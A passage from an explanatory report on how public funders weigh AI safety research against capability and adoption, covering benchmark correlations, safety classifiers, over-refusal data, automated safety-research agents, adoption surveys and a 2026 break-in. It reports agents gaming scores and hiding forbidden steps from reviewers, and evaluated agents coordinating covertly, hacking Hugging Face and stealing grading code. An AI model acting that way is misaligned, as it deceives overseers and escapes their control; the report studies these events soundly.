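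Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the tax. One is to merge the model's parameters from before and after safety training, which worked best among the methods Lin and colleagues compared. Another is to freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning while training the rest of the model to be safe. According to the 2025 survey, merging still leaves a slight loss.

### Needless refusals and running costs

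A model can keep its test scores and still become less useful if it refuses harmless requests, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a computer process. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored test items. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The study compared different models, so it shows what developers have achieved so far and doesn't prove that a model must refuse more harmless requests in order to refuse more harmful ones.

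Comparisons between a few models can also suggest a conflict that isn't there. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models avoided carrying out harmful tasks with how well they recognised harmless behaviour in records of AI agents at work. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation across seven models was −0.64, so the models that were better at avoiding harmful tasks seemed to be worse at recognising harmless behaviour. When the comparison was extended to 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. The researchers then drew groups of seven at random from the 18, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

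Some safeguards check what goes into and comes out of a model without changing the model itself. Anthropic does this with classifiers, separate AI models that look for dangerous content in conversations with Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that in the company's automated tests the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The full paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which is about 19 conversations and too few to rule out chance. The classifiers also added 23.7 per cent to the computing power needed to run the model, a large expense for a company with millions of users.

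A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) acknowledged that these drawbacks had limited the system's practical use and described a new one that needs less computing and has a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new system adds about 1 per cent to computing costs. It saves computing by checking in two stages. A probe that needs very little computing reads Claude's internal signals, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a more powerful classifier. For a company that spent $1 billion a year on running its models, the old system would have added $237 million and the new one would add about $10 million.

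Research can therefore greatly reduce the alignment tax on a given safeguard. But Anthropic pays for its own computing, so it had a strong reason to fund this research itself. A public grant for the same work would probably have replaced company money.

### When safety research makes models more capable

The opposite worry is that safety research does too much to advance capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) compares two hypothetical models meant to improve on model A's score on a safety test. Both score higher, but model B is as capable as A, while model C is more capable. Only B is clearly less dangerous than A, because a more capable model can do more harm as well as more good. C's extra capability is a capabilities externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, and to demonstrate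 the improvement by measuring both.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Image models that classify more accurately also tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher could raise the safety score just by building a better image model. Some methods improve anomaly detection while hardly changing accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika would count only those as safety progress.

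A funder of applied research would see model C differently, because its extra ability is an added benefit. A company would too, because a safety method that improves the product has no alignment tax and can spread without regulation. The same gain in a test score can be a reason for or against a grant, depending on whether the funder thinks faster progress in general capability is good.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak of a safety-capabilities ratio, but safety and capabilities have no common unit. Suppose one method adds 10 points to a safety test score and 1 point to a capability test score, while another adds 20 and 4. The first has the better ratio, but the second improves safety more. Choosing between them requires judging how dangerous the extra 3 points of capability are, which the tests can't measure.

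They reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capability in order to study more advanced systems. They say that many neglected safety problems don't require it, and that other people will advance capability anyway. That is a good reason not to spend safety money on capability. It also means that a small capabilities externality from a public grant does little harm, since companies are already advancing capability on a vast scale. A large externality would matter more, and Gan's advice to fix safety's share of computing power early depends on there being no large externality.

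### Which safety tests improve with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning, and put all the tests on the same scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models. They took this sum, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation across the tests, as each model's capability score.

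The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety test, scoring every test so that higher meant safer. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so a safety test with a correlation that high is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low. The table shows some of their results.

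| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
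| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves well in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. More capable models knew more about ethics, but they behaved worse in the games and flattered users more. Their knowledge relevant to weapons also grew along with their other knowledge. Ren and colleagues concluded that AI doesn't necessarily become safer as it becomes more capable.

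The way researchers score a safety test can determine how closely its results track a model's accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct about 70 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways on the same questions. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. They differ because the Brier score adds calibration error to a second quantity, which shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A developer could therefore report a better Brier score for a new model that was more accurate but no better calibrated.

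These correlations don't show that safety research made models more capable, because they come from comparing finished models, without tracing where the improvements came from. They are more informative about crowding out. If a safety property improves whenever companies build larger models, it will probably improve without a public grant. Ren and colleagues therefore advise researchers to work on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow, which by their results would include sycophancy and the misuse of dangerous knowledge. However, a property can improve with capability and still not be good enough, and a hospital that needs a truthful model this year may not want to wait for the next generation.

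Later studies have supported the main finding. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked models quite differently. In one widely used bias test, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and then has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and the test's results resembled those of reasoning tests more than those of other bias tests. This test is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model.

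*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data and looked only at tests that don't track capability. Apart from three tests of jailbreak resistance, most of them correlated little with one another. These tests therefore measure several separate properties, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Some tests also give high scores for the wrong reasons. Wang and colleagues examined a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and decides whether each was safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. On another benchmark, an agent that tries to do something harmful and fails counts as safe, so incompetence can raise its score. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the less capable of the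 18 models compared on that benchmark, scored highest.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether more capable models were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behaviour. When the researchers added newer models, for a total of 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16, which is consistent with no relationship. Models with similar capability scores from different companies often differed in safety. This is some evidence that safety depends on developers' choices, and so that research on better methods could change it, though the study wasn't designed to establish causes.

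### The dispute over human feedback

Learning from human feedback is the best-known case of safety research with a large commercial effect. Christiano and colleagues developed it in 2017, partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down, and it became the basis of commercial chatbots. People still disagree about whether this was a success for safety.

Christiano also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, which defends the method on several grounds. A technique with a high alignment tax may never be adopted and gives companies a reason to prefer unaligned systems, so one with a low tax that customers like is good news. Researchers who work on real products quickly learn what fails. Several proposals for aligning systems more capable than people also include human feedback. The paper acknowledges that this approach doesn't directly address the problems that will arise only with such systems.

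Hendrycks and Mazeika object that users prefer smarter models, so training a model on users' preferences over tasks such as summarising and coding amounts to making it more intelligent. They would rather researchers taught models about lasting human values. Ren and colleagues later supported this criticism by finding that two popular measures of how well models satisfy people, MT-Bench and the public voting site Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with capability. They concluded that a laboratory could improve its alignment scores without making its models safer.

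InstructGPT offers evidence for both sides. It invented facts half as often as GPT-3, which is a safety gain by most definitions and also benefits users. People also preferred an InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, a large commercial gain from an alignment project. But when someone explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's, because a model that does what its user wants is safe for other people only if the user's intentions are good.

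The critics' larger claim is that human feedback brought forward the race to build more powerful systems. Nobody can test this by training models, because it depends on how soon someone would have made a popular chatbot without it. In the formula for the value of a public pound, human feedback clearly had a positive *s*, since it made AI far more useful to the economy. If it also left less time to solve harder safety problems, its *b* as safety research was smaller than its developers hoped. A ministry that wants both growth and safety could reasonably regard it as one of the best investments in AI research, while a funder mainly worried about extinction might wish it had come later.

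### AI systems that do safety research

Capability can help safety in return if capable models do the research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine AI agents an open problem in April 2026. People may one day have to supervise AI systems cleverer than themselves, and researchers study this by having a weak model train a strong one. The weak model labels examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. The share of the gap that a method recovers is

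(*student* − *teacher*) / (*best* − *teacher*),

where *teacher* is the weak model's score, *student* is the strong model's score after learning from it, and *best* is what the strong model scores after learning from correct labels. With invented scores of 60 for the teacher and 80 for the best case, recovering 0.23 of the gap would mean a student score of 64.6, and recovering 0.97 would mean 79.4.

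Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and recovered 0.97 within five days. Their work cost about $18,000 in total, less than the smallest grant from Britain's Alignment Project.

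The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another of their methods failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a much larger Claude model with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also gamed the scoring by picking out lucky runs, finding accidental patterns in the test data, and working out some of the hidden answers from the scores they received. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

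A second experiment, in August 2026, covered more problems and had stricter controls. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and leaks of personal information. Each team had up to 48 hours. Agents proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received its scores on three to five safety tests. Other AI models read the agents' code and rejected methods that broke the rules.

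The experiment also measured the alignment tax. An evaluation program disqualified any method that lowered the model's score in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions by more than chance could explain. The best remaining methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In these cases safety improved without a measurable loss of usefulness, though the program could have missed a small loss. The three capability tests also leave out much of what businesses pay for, such as long coding tasks.

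The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven problems for which the humans made proposals. On three of the seven, no human idea improved the results of every safety test while keeping the model's capability intact. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the training chips, compared with $150 an hour for a person.

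The team found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, and some had hidden a forbidden step from the reviewers. The figure includes only the cases that the monitors caught. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports a related worry from another study, in which teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

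These results support Castro's argument that better models give safety researchers better tools. But this is a weak argument for spending public money on general capability, because companies have already paid for these models. A public funder can rent them, as long as companies allow it, and buy far more safety research per pound than it could two years ago. Anthropic ran both experiments and sells the models that did the work, so it would be worth paying an independent group to repeat the experiments with the published code.

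Research is cheap only where a score can show whether a method works. Chen and colleagues chose problems with established tests, and warn that an automated researcher could be dangerous where people have to judge the results themselves and may overlook its mistakes. AI agents that pursue a bad benchmark would find ways to score well on it much faster than people would. When Chen and colleagues let agents work towards a single benchmark, the resulting method didn't carry over to other tests of the same behaviour. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing good tests, which people still have to do.

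### What a grant committee can ask for

Good tests are a strong candidate for public money. Every laboratory can use them, and a company gains little from exposing flaws in a benchmark it cites in its own press releases. Checking tests also takes fairly little computing. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on a single advanced chip for their whole study, or five and a half days on a machine with eight, and they published the results so that others could compare new tests with existing ones. Ren and colleagues want the creators of every new safety benchmark to report how closely it tracks capability.

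A committee could require applicants to test the same model before and after applying a safety method, and to report harmful answers, needless refusals, capability and running costs together. Huang and colleagues' short refusals would look excellent if only harmful answers were reported. The committee could also keep one test secret until the end, as Chen and colleagues did. Applicants would then find it harder to win a grant by presenting a capability project as safety research, which Ren and colleagues think some researchers have an incentive to do.

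These figures would help a committee choose between two safety projects, but would be little help in choosing between a safety project and a trial like EDITH. Suppose a new method cuts harmful answers from 60 to 1 per cent. The number of people it protects depends on who would have asked the questions, whether they could have found the answers elsewhere, and what they would have done with them. The fictional blackmail scenarios are an even weaker guide to the chance of a catastrophe.

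A benchmark cannot show how much an alignment tax matters to the economy. A loss of 7 points on hard science questions could make a tool useless to chemists but go unnoticed in one that summarises letters for a council. A bank might accept a slower, more cautious model if that was the only kind its regulator would approve, in which case the safety work would have made the product usable.

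## What deployed AI shows about benefits, trust and adoption

Once people use AI at work, researchers can observe some things that benchmarks don't measure: how much more the users produce, why other firms hesitate to adopt it, and who bears the losses when a system fails.

### Productivity in one company

The best-known evidence that AI improves ordinary work comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a large American software company and its subcontractors. The company introduced an assistant, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, that read each customer's chat and suggested replies. Workers could edit or ignore the suggestions. Workers got the assistant at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting for it.

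Workers with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced workers gained about 30 per cent. People with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as people with more than six months' experience who lacked it. Workers also seem to have learned from the assistant, because they stayed faster than before even when it broke down. The most skilled workers gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the routines of the best performers.

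The 15 per cent gain is weak evidence of what a public grant would achieve, because the software company had good reason to pay for the assistant without one. Public funders have a better case for paying for the study, since any employer can use its finding that novices gain most.

An accurate tool doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the AI alone or the best human decision-makers. This is a reason to run trials like EDITH, which compares whole ways of reading mammograms rather than testing only the software.

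### A public archive and AlphaFold

Public money had a clearer role in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape largely determines what it does in the body, and working it out by experiment is slow and expensive. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on experimental results that scientists have deposited since 1971 in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory's *AlphaFold uses open data and AI to discover the 3D protein universe* quotes John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, calling public data "essential" to its development.

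The archive now holds more than 200,000 structures. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, by the archive's American operator, estimates that replacing them would cost about $100,000 each, or more than $20 billion in all. This estimate doesn't measure what the data are worth or what governments spent to make AlphaFold possible. Scientists studied most of these proteins for other reasons, so making the results useful for AI added only the cost of storing them in a standard form and requiring people to share them. UKRI's *Open data key to solving the protein structure prediction problem* credits AlphaFold's success to sharing policies by funders and journals as well as to long-term research funding.

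The case supports ITIF's and CNAS's argument that governments should pay for shared data. Once the 200,000 structures existed, a private laboratory spent its own money on the AI, so *c* in the formula was probably negative. But AlphaFold is a famous success, and many public archives have led to nothing comparable. The main result also came about half a century after the archive opened in 1971, and a committee that judged the archive then by its likely benefits to AI would have had no grounds for funding it.

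### Gains across the economy

Evidence on whole economies is weaker. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the business association Eurochambres, found that labour productivity in Europe between 2021 and 2025 was higher where more firms used AI, especially for image recognition and process automation. The method controlled for differences that stayed constant over time, such as a country's long-standing lead in technology, but could not rule out that businesses bought AI because they were already doing well. The same doubt applies to American data in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), where firms that used AI more widely also performed better commercially. According to TechInformed, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found gains that varied by industry and forecast that they would strengthen in 2026,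 mainly in finance and highly skilled services.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of firms saw no effect from AI on their productivity over the previous three years, though firms expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. In a survey by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), three-quarters of the firms that used AI said it had made their workers more productive, but 77 per cent had seen no change in revenue.

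A gain of 15 per cent among support workers can mean almost no gain across a company. Suppose that 30 per cent of a firm's staff use AI, the average DSIT found among adopters, and that it speeds up a fifth of their work by 15 per cent. The firm's output per hour rises by roughly 0.3 × 0.2 × 15 = 0.9 per cent, too little for most managers to detect. If everyone used AI for half of their work, the gain would be about 7.5 per cent. Much of the remaining benefit from existing models therefore depends on how widely firms use them, and a funder who wants growth needs to know what stops firms from using them more.

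### Why firms don't use AI

Adoption is rising quickly. Among British firms with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from about 12 per cent in late 2023 to 35 per cent in June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) gives 37 per cent for Germany, up from 26 per cent a year earlier, and Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points. American use looks lower, at 17 to 20 per cent in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), partly because that survey includes the smallest employers.

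Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption, but a survey by his own department, DSIT, gives this limited support. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* surveyed 3,500 firms by telephone in early 2025, asking what prevented them from adopting AI, or had in the past. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put a similar question to firms that had considered AI but didn't use it. The table shows DSIT's results alongside Eurostat's for 2025. The Eurostat figure on cost comes from AI World, and the other Eurostat figures come from *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, published by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry.

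| Reason | British firms | EU firms that had considered AI |
|---|---|---|
| No use for it | 71% | 17.8% |
| Lack of skills or expertise | 60% | 70.3% |
| Unclear regulation or legal consequences | 28% | 53.6% |
| Data protection and privacy | not listed | 52.7% |
| Cost | 23% | 38.4% |

A further 22 per cent of the British firms mentioned ethical concerns. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) analysed Eurostat's data for firms with 50 to 249 employees, which mentioned ethics only about a third as often as expertise.

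Lack of need comes first in Britain and last in the EU mainly because the two surveys asked different groups of firms. DSIT asked all firms, including builders and shopkeepers who had never considered using AI. Eurostat's percentages cover only the 11.1 per cent of firms that had considered AI but not adopted it. Of those firms, 70.3 per cent cited missing expertise, which is 7.8 per cent of all EU firms.

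American evidence resembles the British. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) found that, in the Census Bureau's first detailed survey on AI, firms most often didn't use AI because it didn't seem applicable to their business. Individuals give similar answers. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), 64 per cent of Europeans who didn't use generative AI said this was mainly because they felt no need to, and only 7 per cent named privacy or security.

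By June 2026, 41 per cent of the British firms in the ONS survey reported no barriers to adopting AI. The rest usually cited expertise and cost, and less often regulation and employees' concerns. Need and skills therefore rank above safety and trust for most businesses. However, European firms that have seriously considered AI rank law and privacy high among their concerns and broader ethical worries low.

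DSIT's summary, however, describes ethical concerns as the most significant barrier. Of the firms that mentioned ethics, 80 per cent called it significant, compared with 60 per cent for skills, but far fewer firms mentioned ethics. Multiplying the share of firms that mentioned each barrier by the share of those that called it significant gives about 18 per cent of all firms for ethics and 36 per cent for skills. The ethical concern was often about job losses, and making a model more truthful or harder to misuse would not prevent those.

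DSIT also interviewed 100 of the firms at length. Most said that worries about trust had not stopped or delayed their use of AI, but there were exceptions. One transport company tried cameras meant to detect people and moving objects near its lorries, found them unreliable, and didn't install them across its fleet. An architecture practice wanted to know who would be liable if AI made a mistake in a building's design. Better assurance might have changed the transport company's decision, but the architects needed an answer from lawyers or legislators.

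These surveys may understate the importance of safety. A manager who thinks AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using may answer that the firm has no need for it. The surveys also leave out some of the places where mistakes matter most. DSIT did not set out to survey health, education or public administration. The ONS and Eurostat both exclude finance, and the ONS also excludes public hospitals and schools. A hospital may need evidence of safety before it can start using AI, unlike a shop, which can try a chatbot and drop it.

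### Stated reasons and causal evidence

Even a complete and accurate list of firms' reasons for not adopting AI would not show what they would do if those reasons disappeared. A firm that complains about privacy might still not adopt a fully private system because nobody has time to learn it. A firm might also buy sooner if an independent laboratory had tested the product, even if it had never mentioned safety.

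Surveys of trust have the same limitation. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie and colleagues, 2025), published by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of these, 66 per cent used AI regularly but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so at least 20 per cent used it regularly without being willing to trust it. People in emerging economies trusted AI more and used it more. Trust may lead to use, but people may also come to trust AI by using it, or may do both because they see more to gain.

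Experiments can separate these explanations, and psychologists have run some on individuals. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between a person's forecasts and a statistical program's. Those who had first watched the program make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. In later experiments, the researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect program if they could adjust its answers slightly.

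These experiments are causal evidence that visible errors can reduce use and that a sense of control can increase it. They don't show how much a national programme of safety research would speed up adoption by firms. The result on control also complicates the argument that safety work leads to adoption, because people became more willing to use a program that was no more accurate.

A government could test the argument directly by offering independent test results for AI tools to a random half of the clinics or small firms considering them, then counting how many in each half had adopted one a year later. A second group could get staff training of the same value, since skills matter more in the surveys. The comparison would show which of the two brings more adoption per pound. Even if safety doesn't ensure adoption, as ITIF points out, a ministry setting a budget needs to know how much the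 test results increase it, if at all.

### What the failures of 2026 cost

Safety research can also protect the economy by preventing accidents that interrupt useful work. In the most prominent recent case, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to METR's investigation, published in August 2026, about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal its answers. OpenAI later said five agents had also run commands on its research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

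OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the following months. According to Axios, it announced on 18 August a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). That lapse was separate from the break-in, so the second delay should not be attributed to the break-in.

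The pauses delayed the development of future models, but customers kept the products they already used. OpenAI released new models in November, so any delay for customers was probably short. The cost to the company is harder to judge. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2026 computing commitments at about $50 billion, or $137 million a day. If a tenth of that computing (an invented share) had stood idle for the 11 days of the September pause, OpenAI would have wasted about $150 million, several times the whole budget of Britain's Alignment Project. The true figure could be much lower, because OpenAI could have used the machines for other work.

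Hugging Face also had to deal with the intrusion, and METR's staff spent time investigating it. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins, OpenAI may have to bear more of the cost, but for now taxpayers are funding the state's side of the case.

More research might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's remedies included training its most advanced models without live internet access and building a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. Disconnecting a dangerous experiment from the internet is an old precaution, so the incident is better evidence for applying known safeguards, and for having inspectors check that companies do so, than for new discoveries. The message board is a stronger argument for research, because detecting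 hundreds of agents coordinating in an unexpected way is harder than cutting off internet access. The pauses also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to pay for containment itself.

There is also no good evidence yet on whether the incident put customers off. The British figures date from June 2026 and the Finnish ones from the spring, both before the attack. The next surveys could show a slowdown, but it would be hard to separate the incident's effect from that of everything else that happened to AI that autumn.

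### The comparison with nuclear power

People who fear that one accident could set back a whole technology often cite Three Mile Island. In March 1979 an equipment fault and operators' mistakes caused part of a reactor core to melt at the Pennsylvania power station. Little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. The economic damage was much larger. The clean-up took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion, which the owner shared with its customers, insurers, other electricity companies and the government. The federal regulator stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. The site's undamaged second reactor stayed shut until October 1985.

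A modest amount of research or training would have been an excellent investment in nuclear power if it could have prevented the accident. The industry drew a similar conclusion and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and spread good practice. American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. Better-run plants have fewer accidents and fewer shutdowns, so safety and usefulness went together. But owners had other reasons to improve, including competition after some states deregulated their electricity markets.

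The Three Mile Island accident was only one cause of the nuclear industry's decline. Utilities had cancelled dozens of planned reactors before 1979 because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. They eventually cancelled every American reactor ordered between 1974 and the accident. Anyone who blames the whole decline on the accident will overestimate how much a comparable accident would set back AI.

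AI also differs from nuclear power in ways that have so far made the reaction milder. A regulator could keep an undamaged reactor closed for six and a half years because nobody may run one without a licence. No American agency has that power over AI models in general, and the September pause lasted 11 days at one company while its rivals carried on. A developer can also change a model in weeks, whereas a new safety rule can force a builder to tear out finished parts of a reactor while interest builds up on its loans. Data centres are more like reactors in this respect. Companies borrow heavily to build them and need the revenue, so a long, industry-wide halt could do lasting financial damage.

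The break-in also frightened far fewer people than Three Mile Island, where pregnant women and families with small children left their homes. An AI accident that killed people might provoke a stronger response, and governments could then pass licensing laws. The nuclear case shows that this kind of setback is possible, but it gives no basis for estimating how likely it is in AI.

Supporters of applications can draw a different lesson from the same history. Coal plants supplied some of the electricity that cancelled reactors would have produced, and air pollution from coal has killed far more people than American nuclear power has. If the public and regulators overreacted, the accident's greatest harm was the loss of a cleaner technology. This is a reason to avoid excessive restrictions after an AI accident, and also to spend more on preventing one, since nobody can count on a measured response.

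### What use can reveal about research

Deployed systems provide good evidence about frequent failures. If an AI tool misreads one scan in 1,000, a health service that checks 100,000 scans will find about 100 errors. If researchers then improve the tool and the next 100,000 scans contain only 50 errors, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Benefits such as minutes saved per patient are just as easy to count, so data from deployed systems can show the value of both applied research and everyday assurance.

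Experience is a poor guide to rare disasters. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10 per cent a year, there would still be a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of getting through ten years without one. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the risk was small. It would be weaker still if the systems at the end of the decade were much more capable than those at the start.

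Looking only at deployed products also favours applied research over safety research. Failed projects never reach a customer, so the average benefit of products in use exceeds the average return on the research that funders paid for. The benefits of safety research are harder to count, because when it succeeds, an accident doesn't happen. For example, nobody can list the break-ins that earlier work on containment prevented, though the one at Hugging Face is on record.

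Observation alone also can't isolate the effect of one more grant. The support workers' 15 per cent gain came from decades of university and company research on language, chips and statistics, so it doesn't show what another £10 million would add. Public bodies can, however, learn more from the AI they buy. The software company could measure its results because it introduced the tool in stages. A hospital system or tax office could do the same, choosing at random which offices get a new tool first. If staff recorded errors and near misses as well as time saved, the rollout would produce evidence on both usefulness and safety.

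## How much public money and published research goes to each goal

Few governments divide their AI research budgets by goal, so researchers estimate the split from grants, papers and budget announcements. Their estimates of safety's share range from 0.2 to 18 per cent, depending on what they count.

### Keywords, classifiers and budget lines

The simplest way to measure public funding for AI research is to search grant databases for terms such as "machine learning". For the OECD study *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*, Yamashita and colleagues (2021) drew up a list of key terms and used software to search for them in 13 funding databases from eight member countries and the European Union. According to ITIF's (2021) summary of their count, AI research funding grew from $207 million in 2001 to nearly $3.6 billion in 2019.

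Some of that growth may come from a change in vocabulary. A statistician who called a project "pattern recognition" in 2001 might have called the same project "machine learning" in 2019. Keywords are even less reliable for finding safety research. A search for "safety" would pick up a project that uses AI to prevent road accidents, but miss a study of what goes on inside a model if its abstract didn't mention safety.

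A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, can do better. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses one to count AI safety papers. Analysts first read a set of articles and marked whether each was about AI safety. The team then wrote simple rules based on clues such as keywords and year of publication, and kept those that were right at least 74 per cent of the time. Together the rules labelled a much larger set of articles, and the classifier learned from those labels. ETO then ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its collection.

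Small classification errors matter a lot when the topic being counted is rare. Suppose 20,000 of a million articles (2 per cent) are about safety. A classifier that finds 16,000 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other articles will report 25,800 safety articles, or 2.6 per cent.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimates that NSF was spending around $20 million a year on programmes devoted to trustworthy AI, or about 2.5 per cent of the nearly $800 million a year it spent on AI research. This figure excludes safety research funded through NSF's general programmes, which is most of the safety research NSF funds.

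### What American grants pay for

To find the rest, the Federation's analysts read individual grants from NSF's computing directorate, its main funder of AI research. They covered fiscal years 2018 to 2022, a period that ended two months before ChatGPT appeared. A keyword search returned about 1,000 grants a year, many of which had little to do with AI. The analysts drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and discarded those that weren't about AI. They classified each remaining grant by its main purpose: improving AI's capabilities, applying existing methods to another field, or one of four kinds of trustworthiness.

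About 10 to 15 per cent of the AI money each year went to research whose main purpose was trustworthiness, with no clear trend. Robustness, which included other research on preventing failures, received about 6 per cent. Interpretability and fairness received about 2 per cent each. Research on protecting personal data when training models grew from almost nothing in 2018 to about 5 or 6 per cent in 2022. Trustworthiness's share over the five years was roughly 18 per cent when the analysts also counted grants that had it as a secondary aim.

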